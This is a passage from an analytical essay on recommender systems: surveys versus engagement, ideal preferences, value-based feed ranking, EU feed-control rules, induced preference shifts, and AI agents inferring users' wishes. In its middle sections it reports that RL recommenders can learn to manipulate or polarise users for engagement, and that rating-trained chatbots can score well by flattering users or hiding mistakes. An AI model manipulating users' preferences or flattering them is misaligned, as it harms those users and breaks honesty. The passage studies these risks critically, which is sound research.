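Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in a video feed, using between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. One was Meta's question about interests. Another was "Was this video worth your time?" The third, their own, asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They call what it measures "retentive relevance". They then tried to predict who would come back the next day, using everything they knew about each user, with and without the answer to one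 of the questions:

| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus "likely to return for more" | 83.0% |

Only the last question helped. In a 14-day test, ranking videos by predicted answers to it raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, or about one extra session for every 3,300. Users pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often, and reported content fell by about 1.4%.

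These results are a good reason for a company that wants people back tomorrow to prefer the third question, but a poor reason for Marek to prefer it. Whether a clip was worth his time is separate from whether he will open the app tomorrow, so his answer about the first can be valuable even if it doesn't predict the second. Similarly, a smoker who says she will very likely buy another packet is making an honest forecast, but that isn't evidence that she wants to go on smoking. A company that chooses its survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to drop the ones that could reveal regret.

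People's average answers about returning for a type of content correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether it was worth their time, so a feed that improves on one will often improve on the other. Reports and "not interested" presses also fell, which suggests that users found the new feed less irritating. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that two weeks of data can't establish any longer-term value to users.

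Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", comes closer to asking whether people are glad they watched. Viewers can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain", but they see the question only after at least seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers don't cover clips they rejected at once. The surveys that Bakhshi and colleagues used could also appear after a skipped video. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and viewing time rose by about half a per cent in both. Li and colleagues take the extra viewing as a sign of lasting value to users. But in the model of Marek's evenings, longer viewing could be good or bad for him, and the seven-day test can't distinguish between the two.

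Their check on the questionnaire has a similar weakness. They found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also liked and watched it more than they usually would, and concluded that the answers were reliable. But they asked people because likes and viewing time are an unreliable guide to satisfaction. The most important answers are those that disagree with behaviour, such as Marek's when he watches to the end and then says he is dissatisfied, and this check treats them as evidence that the survey is unreliable.

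Users have probably gained when surveys made feeds both more satisfying and more engaging, but the published results depend on which changes a company adopts. Suppose a service tests ten changes that would each leave viewers more satisfied with their evenings, and six of them also reduce viewing time. If it keeps only the other four, every published test will show satisfaction and engagement rising together, and readers may conclude that the two never conflict. The published tests from Meta and Kuaishou therefore show that surveys can increase engagement, but they give little idea of what a feed would look like if people's answers could override engagement.

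### What people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when people's actual and ideal preferences conflict. They asked 898 people to rate 52 posts of news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The second question resembles Frankfurt's question of which desires a person wants to have, but it doesn't give people the information that Railton's account requires.

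The researchers trained separate models to predict each kind of rating. Then 6,488 new participants looked at 42 of the posts and said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The models used these answers to predict which of ten further articles each person would want most and which they would ideally want most. Each participant got one of these two articles or a random one from the ten. The two predictions were often the same, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

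| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal article less but valued it more, and a survey about interests or satisfaction alone would not have revealed both. People also said they were slightly more inclined to return to the service that tempted them less. That gives companies some reason to hope, though this was only a stated intention and nobody had to pay.

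Everyone had to read the recommended article, including the 60% of the ideal group who had chosen not to. On a real service, most of those people would have read something else. The benefits were about as large among people who did choose their article, so the forced reading doesn't explain them. But if fewer people accepted a service's recommendations, fewer would get the benefits.

The trade-off was also unusually favorable, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for the large differences between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. When they simulated the recommendations on the first group, switching from the actual to the ideal article lowered how much people wanted to read the recommended article by about 4 points on a 100-point scale and raised how much they ideally wanted to read it by about 15. When people choose clips on an ordinary evening, the gain might be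 much smaller for the same loss.

Participants may also have given answers they thought were respectable. Someone who has just read about pensions may report being better off because such articles are supposed to help, and the study didn't follow up to see whether anyone saved money. A hedonist could fairly argue that the people who read about the scandal spent their two minutes better because they enjoyed them more. Still, participants reported when they had enjoyed an article less, so they weren't simply praising whatever sounded good for them.

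### Feeds ranked by chosen values

People can also say what they care about in general and let the system work out which posts fit. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a tool that gives X users a slider for each of the 19 values on Schwartz's list, running from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The tool multiplies each rating by that value's slider setting and adds up the results. If Lena sets caring to 1, reputation to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for reputation gets a total of 4 − 1 = 3.

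The researchers showed 141 users two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that the person held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several about 62%.

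For the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like the rank correlation in Epstein and colleagues' study, it runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.06, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

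That claim is stronger than the correlation supports. An alphabetical ranking would also be uncorrelated with X's, and that wouldn't show a fault in X's ranking. The sliders don't measure whether a post is funny, recent or from a friend, and participants had to say which feed matched their settings, not which one they would rather read. All the posts also came from the For You feed, so X had already selected them for engagement. Similarly, height may have little to do with who scores most among professional basketball players, even though it had a lot to do with who became a professional. The two rankings might agree more closely or less closely across all the posts on X.

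The result does establish that the choice of target matters a great deal. Two systems can start with the same couple of hundred posts, both be described as giving Lena what she wants, and rank the posts in almost completely different orders. To find out which system she would keep, we would need a trial that lasted weeks and let users switch back whenever they liked.

### Controls that few people use

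Even well-designed sliders don't help people who never open them. In August 2026, a former Meta data scientist testified in court about an Instagram feature that reminds teenagers to take a break if they switch it on. About two in a thousand did, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. The witness told the jury that Meta, because of its core metrics, had rejected a proposal to switch the reminder on by default. The reminder limits time and doesn't change what is in a feed, but feed controls face the same obstacle because people have to know that a setting exists, find it and believe it will work.

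Many people try to steer their feeds by changing their behavior instead of the settings. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users described lingering on posts they wanted more of, refreshing the feed, and even talking about a topic aloud in the hope that the platform was listening. Twelve had stopped using an app or moved to another when the recommendations became repetitive. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed full of AI, and stayed away until there was less of it. These users plainly wanted control over their feeds, so low use of the official settings is weak evidence that people are content.

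Designers also have to decide how much a stated wish should count. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily news email whose subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics. The system makes one ranking from these ratings and another from clicks, then merges them. If Ana says she has no interest in sport but clicks on every football result, it isn't obvious which ranking should count more. The team found no earlier research that used readers' declared interests this way, so it relies largely on reading the recommendations and judging whether they seem right.

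Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer users at least one version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as viewing history. The threshold is 45 million users in the EU (European Commission, 2025). A platform may still make the profiled version the default, but if it offers several versions, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them directly and easily from the place where they see the content. Article 25 forbids designs that distort people's choices.

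Companies have met these duties in ways that make the option easy to miss. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram hid the non-profiled feed and returned to the profiled one whenever a user reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to remember it. Meta had changed its apps for most Dutch users by early January 2026. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

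YouTube users who want recommendations without profiling have to switch off watch history and lose the record of everything they have watched, according to *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights network EDRi filed with the Belgian regulator. The account setup screens don't mention that such recommendations exist. EDRi is a campaigning organisation and argues that Google profits from the arrangement, but the steps it describes are easy to check.

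Official audits have caught little of this. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes EY auditors who inspected Facebook and found the control "directly and easily accessible", the same requirement that the Amsterdam court found Meta had failed to meet. The auditors checked that the control existed but didn't study how users experience it.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many Europeans use the option. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research that would include this question. The closest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which about a quarter of the X users started on the chronological feed. That feed was one tap away from the default, so the figure may indicate how many people switch when switching is easy. It can't be compared directly with the two in a thousand on Instagram, because the people and the features were different.

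Polls suggest much larger demand. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* also reports that 55% felt some discomfort with behavioural profiling. The pollsters were working for campaigners, and people who dislike the idea of profiling may not have pictured the feed they would get without it. Default settings, by contrast, bias the usage figures towards understating demand. A fairer test would have every user try each feed for a week, then ask them once to choose, with neither preselected.

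Such a test would still compare only two feeds. Without profiling, the ranking uses no personal data, and Lena sees something like the newest posts first. If she would rather have a feed with more about caring and less about reputation, the law doesn't require any platform to let her ask for it.

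## When recommendations change what people want

A survey or a slider records what someone wants on the day they answer. Suppose Lena asks for fewer posts about reputation in March, spends the spring with a feed full of successful people anyway, and asks for more posts about reputation in June. The feed now suits her better than it did in March, but only because what she wants has changed.

A recommender can raise its score by finding things a person already wants, or by making the person easier to satisfy. If its recommendations change what the person wants, the change is called an induced preference shift. In the earlier model of Marek's evenings, crime shows could keep him watching too long but could not change his tastes.

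### Two evenings with Lena

Suppose Lena uses a video service on two evenings and watches one video each time. She likes cooking videos and is lukewarm about true crime, but a single crime episode is enough to change her taste:

| Lena's taste | Cooking video | Crime episode |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| After one crime episode | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

A short-sighted recommender, which maximises only the current evening's viewing, shows her cooking on both evenings and gets 20 minutes. A recommender that maximises the total shows her crime twice and gets 6 + 20 = 26 minutes. She watches 4 minutes less on the first evening but 10 more on the second. If the recommender gives the second evening a weight of γ, showing crime twice is better when 6 + 20γ > 10 + 10γ, which is true when γ is above 0.4.

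The long-horizon system can do this without a concept of taste. Engineers can build such a system with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which sequences earn the most total reward. Showing crime and then more crime earns more reward, so the system learns to do that.

A long horizon can also protect Lena. Suppose she would normally watch for 10 minutes tonight and 10 tomorrow. With a misleading thumbnail, she would watch for 12 minutes tonight but be so disappointed that she watches for only 5 tomorrow. The short-sighted system uses the thumbnail because it adds 2 minutes tonight. The long-horizon system doesn't, because it would reduce her total over the two days from 20 minutes to 17. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about clickbait, and mentions that avoiding it was one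 of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

### Russell's claim about clicks

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of that paper, argued in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already change their users. In Russell's account, the best way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards the extremes, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

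A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences to make them more predictable, but doubts that existing systems do. Making people more predictable is hard, and the small gain from it could easily be lost among random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes new information from a new preference. Lena may have been lukewarm about true crime only because she had never seen a good episode. In that case she has learned something about crime shows, but what she looks for in a programme hasn't changed.

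Russell's wording is also a problem because a system that maximises the chance of the next click would not give up a click today to gain several next month. X's published formula, for example, has no term for how a post will change the person reading it. Some companies do use methods that can optimise for long-term results. Facebook has tried reinforcement learning for its notifications, though it is unclear whether a method that considered only immediate results would have worked as well.

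Companies can also select for changes in taste that no algorithm planned. If a company tests twenty short-sighted recommenders for four months each and keeps the one that people use most, it may be choosing the one that happened to change users' tastes most profitably. Long tests detect effects that short ones miss. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, describes a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect was still growing after four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Changing tastes could explain why these effects grew, but so could habit, or users slowly noticing what had changed.

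### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) made Russell's worry precise in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as manipulating people's opinions through recommendations to get more engagement from them later. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect a user's opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change opinions. Lena's long-horizon recommender exploits it, because it would have shown her cooking videos if crime episodes couldn't change her taste.

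Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a reinforcement-learning system on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session it recommended 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

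The system spent roughly the first quarter of a session working out the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and for the rest of the session it showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse to right-wing users. This can increase total clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing posts raise the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to 75%. The system loses 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 expected clicks while showing those seven posts, but gains 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 from the 15 left-wing posts that follow. The system didn't try to change the centrist's preferences, since nothing it showed would have made that user click more.

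A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for ten rounds and then stayed with whichever had drawn the most clicks per post, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one performed nearly as well. The small difference also suggests that a company could stop tampering and lose little. The whole result depends on the assumption that posts from opponents polarise people, and experiments with real people have had mixed results on this.

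Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect whether a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company releases it. They trained a model on the kind of records companies keep, which show the lists people saw and the items they chose, to estimate people's tastes and how those tastes change. The model can simulate how the same people's tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

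Some of those changes will be harmless, so the method needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest two "safe shifts": no change at all, and the change that would happen if recommendations were random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They claim that a system that stays close to these shifts is unlikely to do much damage, not that either shift is ideal.

They then give the recommender credit for what its choices would be worth to a user with the safe tastes, as well as for actual engagement. Suppose that random recommendations would leave Lena watching cooking for 9 minutes and crime for 8 on the second evening:

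| Lena's viewing, judged by | Cooking twice | Crime twice |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes she has each evening | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| Her starting tastes | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Her tastes after random recommendations | 10 + 9 = 19 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Total | 59 | 52 |

With all three counted equally, even the long-horizon system shows her cooking. The researchers tested the method on simulated users:

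| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system shifted users towards tastes that made their choices less random and let it get more engagement from them. What they then consumed was worth nothing by their original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted them in the same direction, though less. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would notice it.

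The researchers designed this simulated world so that manipulation would be rewarded. Its users also shift their tastes towards whatever they expect the service to supply, partly for convenience. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises some recent models of changing preferences for having little basis in psychology and making implausible predictions. Simulations can show that a system will change its users if they respond in a certain way and the reward favours changing them, but not whether real users respond that way. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of harmful influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

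### What has happened to real people

Most of the evidence from people is about political opinions. Critics fear that recommenders trap users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content or lead them down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme content. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the evidence for both as mixed and complain that almost every paper defines the terms differently.

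Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both ideas on a copy of YouTube they built. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the filter-bubble experiments, participants chose up to five videos in a row. After each one, the site offered four more. For some people, three of the four came from the same side as the video they had just seen, while others got two from each side. A separate experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

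The slanted recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their attitudes. This counts against the idea that a few clicks will radicalise an ordinary viewer. It is weaker evidence against Russell's claim, which concerns changes that build up over months, because each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues also can't rule out larger effects on a small group of vulnerable viewers.

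The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues is the best evidence that a feed can have a lasting influence. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. This suggests that the algorithm's influence continues after people stop using it, since otherwise switching it off should have undone some of the influence.

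The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers worked out what these users' chronological feeds would have contained, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. This could also be why the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no change in attitudes.

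The persistence is an inference, however. The people switched to the algorithmic feed had previously chosen the chronological one, while most of the others had been on the default. The two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Everyone also answered the final survey while still assigned to their experimental feed. And X's algorithm need not have selected posts in order to change people's opinions. It may have promoted activists just because users responded to their posts.

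Lasting changes in behaviour don't always mean that people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a platform's temporary campaign for the public good. People who had seen the campaign still used the platform more after it ended. The researchers found that persuasion and novelty could not explain this pattern. The recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and become better at choosing content for them. An outsider can find it hard to tell whether a recommender has learned someone's taste or changed it.

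There is less evidence about tastes in entertainment. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study by Liang and Willemsen, who nudged Spotify users to explore more varied music. The nudges worked at first, and some change in the users' listening profiles remained. Those profiles can't show whether people came to love the new music or just got used to playing it.

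A service could separate these possibilities by giving two random groups different recommendations for several months, then putting everyone on the same feed. After a few more months, it would let them choose freely from the whole catalogue and ask what they liked. If the groups still differed, the recommendations had probably changed what people wanted as well as the system's model of them.

### Which version of Lena should judge?

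Even a clear result from such a test would not settle whether the service had done Lena any harm. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the answer depends on which of a person's successive preferences should count. Suppose for simplicity that the minutes Lena watches measure exactly how much she wants each video:

| Whose preferences count | Cooking twice | Crime twice |
|---|---|---|
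| Initial: her starting taste judges both evenings | 20 | 12 |
| Current: each evening's taste judges that evening | 20 | 26 |
| Final: her taste at the end judges both evenings | 20 | 40 |

Crime loses by the initial standard and wins by the other two. Carroll and colleagues describe a case against each standard.

The current standard can reward a system for changing what people want, even though it seems sensible to judge a video by the preferences of the person who has to sit through it. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, so the first showing scores −100 points. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at 100. The total returns to zero after the second showing and is positive from the third onwards. The system therefore converts Bob, although he originally wanted never to see such material, even if he later came to believe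 it.

This is even easier under the final standard, where a single dose is enough because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this standard. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes.

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences may prevent changes that the person needs. A therapy chatbot that learned what Charlie wanted when he was unwell would go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he might have outgrown. Such a system can even push people away from the preferences it serves, though it might seem to have nothing to gain by changing anyone. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that respects this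 ambition persuades him to become one. He then can't stand the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

The paper examines eight standards. One relies on a single privileged set of preferences, which could be those of a fully informed self like Railton's A+, but somebody has to decide which set that is. The researchers' own proposal allows influence only if every version of the person that could result considers the outcome at least as good as having no system. This would have saved Bob, but it would also stop a piano teacher from correcting a child who hates practising now and would later be grateful. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many cases only doing nothing meets the standard.

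They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a change most people would welcome. If Lena's example involved jazz instead of true crime, with the same numbers, she would give jazz 6 minutes on the first evening and 20 on the second because she had begun to hear what the musicians were doing. Few people would say that the service had wronged her.

### Jazz, synth-pop and sour grapes

Since the numbers can't tell a good change from a bad one, the difference has to lie in something they leave out. Three candidates are whether the person agreed to the change beforehand, whether they endorse it afterwards, and how it came about. The table applies them to four imaginary cases:

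| Change | Agreed beforehand | Endorses it afterwards | Would accept how it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena asks a music service to teach her to like jazz, and it does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The service plays Lena synth-pop because the rights are cheap, and she comes to like it | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Marek checks his video app forty times a day and hardly enjoys it | No | No | No |
| The service drops documentaries, and Marek decides he never cared for them | No | Yes | Probably not |

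Lena's request for jazz expresses what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Her consent explains why nobody would object to changing her taste, but it would be a mistake to require consent for every change of taste. People acquire most of their tastes without asking for them, from parents, friends and whatever was on the radio. Consent is also partly uninformed, since Lena can't know what it is like to love jazz until she does.

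An earlier request can also conflict with a later one. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If her earlier consent to be changed is binding, the assistant must overrule an adult's choice of food, but if she can withdraw that consent, the assistant can't help her when she needs it.

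Later endorsement correctly counts compulsion as a bad change, because a person who keeps going back to something they no longer enjoy much would probably not endorse having become that way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports signs of this pattern in randomised trials with 3,534 people. The trials varied how strongly chatbots sought a relationship with their users. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking chatbots, people's desire to continue diverged from their enjoyment, and using AI brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. The trials tested only chatbots, so they don't establish that feeds have the same effect.

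It fails for Marek's documentaries. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust them to fit what they can get. Marek used to want documentaries, but the service stopped paying for them, and after some months of crime shows he sincerely says he is happy with what he gets.

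His endorsement can't show that the change was acceptable, because the change produced the endorsement. The same is true of Bob's approval of his conversion. This is also a problem for feeds that learn from surveys. Asking people whether they are glad they watched is better than counting minutes, but a long-horizon system that maximises glad answers can raise its score by lowering people's expectations.

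Adapting one's preferences to what is available isn't always a misfortune. A pianist who goes deaf may come to love painting, and it would be cruel to tell her that the new love doesn't count. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A change in preferences can also be legitimate even if the person doesn't endorse it. Someone who learns how farms treat chickens may lose the taste for chicken and wish they had never found out, but nobody manipulated them.

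Elster distinguishes sour grapes from deliberate efforts to shape one's own desires, such as the Stoics' training in wanting only what they could have. Both can lead to the same contentment, so the difference is in how people reached it. Frankfurt would reply that how Marek acquired his taste for crime shows is irrelevant if he now wholeheartedly identifies with it. That may be right about what to show him tonight, but the service still can't treat his contentment as proof that dropping documentaries was good for him.

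It is hard to judge a change in taste by how it came about, because ordinary tastes also form without our noticing. Lena's taste for synth-pop came from repeated exposure, but so did her liking for her grandmother's soup. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation helps separate deliberate changes from by-products. If the service would have played her synth-pop even if her tastes were fixed, her new taste is a by-product. If it played the music to produce that taste, it was trying to change her. A jazz tutor is also trying to change her taste, but at her request.

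Consent therefore matters most when a system is meant to change what people want. When the change is a by-product, it seems enough that people can find out what happened and have a real chance to go back. Marek's service could put documentaries back on his front page for a month and tell him why they had disappeared. If he starts watching them again, he had only got used to doing without them, but if he still skips them, he may really have lost interest.

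## Handing a choice to an AI agent

If Marek's service brings documentaries back, he can start watching them again, but a traveller whose AI agent has bought the wrong plane ticket may be stuck with it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows the instruction exactly and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

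The traveller would have paid a little more to avoid a night in an airport, but didn't think to mention it. Most preferences go unstated like this. People also prefer not to land at three in the morning or change airports halfway, but nobody lists all of that when booking a flight. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone who had to spell out every detail might as well do the job themselves. On a booking site, the traveller would at least have seen the layover next to the price. An agent that buys without showing the alternatives has to learn the unstated preferences some other way.

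### Telling an agent and showing it

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their wishes to an AI agent better by describing them or by showing it their past choices. In early 2026, 267 American adults made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, such as $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They had at least a minute to write and could still see their earlier choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs similar to the first.

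One agent received a participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the participant's written instructions. Both then chose from the new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent's choice matched the participant's. The agents' choices could decide participants' bonuses, so participants had a reason to write their instructions carefully.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it matched |
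|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from the less obvious pairs were enough to match the instructions, but two from the easy pairs were not. Nearly everyone picks the better lottery when the difference is plain, so an easy choice reveals little about the person.

Giving the agent a person's choices instead of their instructions made only a small difference, about 0.4 of a choice in 13. But an agent that knew nothing about the person already matched 65% of their choices, so the instructions added only 6 percentage points and the choices added 9.

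The trouble seems to be that people struggle to write down what they want, even though words can convey it. The agents ran on the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers also had Claude write a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices. An agent that read only this description matched 73%. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own instructions 239. (Another model, GPT-5.4, wrote less useful descriptions, which did no better than people's own.)

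Choices had the biggest advantage for people whose preferences depart from the standard economic theory of risk. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The theory rules this out because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. To explain this preference, they would have to tell an agent that they value certainty for its own sake, and few people would think to write that. Among participants who showed no such pattern, the two agents did about equally well.

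The agent based on participants' choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent based on their instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the agents to act on their behalf, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which isn't reliably better than chance.

A lottery has only prizes and probabilities, and participants could see both, whereas Ana's weekly grocery order involves a nut allergy, a diet and a guest on Saturday. She can easily state the allergy, but her past orders show only that she doesn't buy nuts, which is also true of people who just dislike them. Her orders are probably a better guide to how much extra she will pay for good olive oil, which she might find hard to put into words. So the lottery result is more likely to carry over to trade-offs like this than to fixed requirements.

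The match rate also assumes that people want what they later choose, which is doubtful for Ana's late-night crisps. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that an agent is harder to evaluate when what people say conflicts with what they do, and models handle such conflicts differently. Among agents given both instructions and past choices, those running on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time when the two pointed to different lotteries, compared with 49% for those running on GPT-5.4. One agent might therefore give Ana's request for no crisps more weight than another would.

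### The right choice for the wrong reason

An agent can make the same choice a person would, but for a different reason. Suppose Ana drinks oat milk because she avoids dairy. One agent orders it for that reason, and another orders it because it is discounted. Both buy the same carton during the discount, but the second may switch to dairy milk when the discount ends.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied what happens when decisions and reasons come apart. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the person has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

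| Adviser matches | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care about your friend |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When participants said which adviser they would want to ask about such a dilemma, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to offer an alternative that is still based on what they care about.

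That may be so, but the researchers inferred each person's "matching" decision from the questionnaire. Someone can value friendship above success and still think their friend would understand. The adviser classed as disagreeing with that person would in fact have agreed with them, so some of the 40% may reflect ordinary agreement.

When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close or screening job applicants, they no longer reliably preferred any one adviser. The adviser that matched both decision and reasons gained about 13 percentage points relative to the one that matched only reasons. This makes sense if people mind a wrong decision less when they can still reject it. However, participants no longer saw what the advisers would say about each task, so the change may have had other causes.

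They could also turn down all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The figures for consulting and acting come from the same six situations, while the drafting figure comes from different ones. All the tasks were hypothetical. Matching someone's values, at least as measured by a questionnaire, was not enough to get permission to act.

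Ana may not care why the agent chose oat milk for a single purchase. The reasons matter more if she gives it a standing order, because they determine what it will buy when prices change or the shop runs out. If the agent states its reason in a line or two, she can correct a mistaken one before that happens.

### Popular films and narrower tastes

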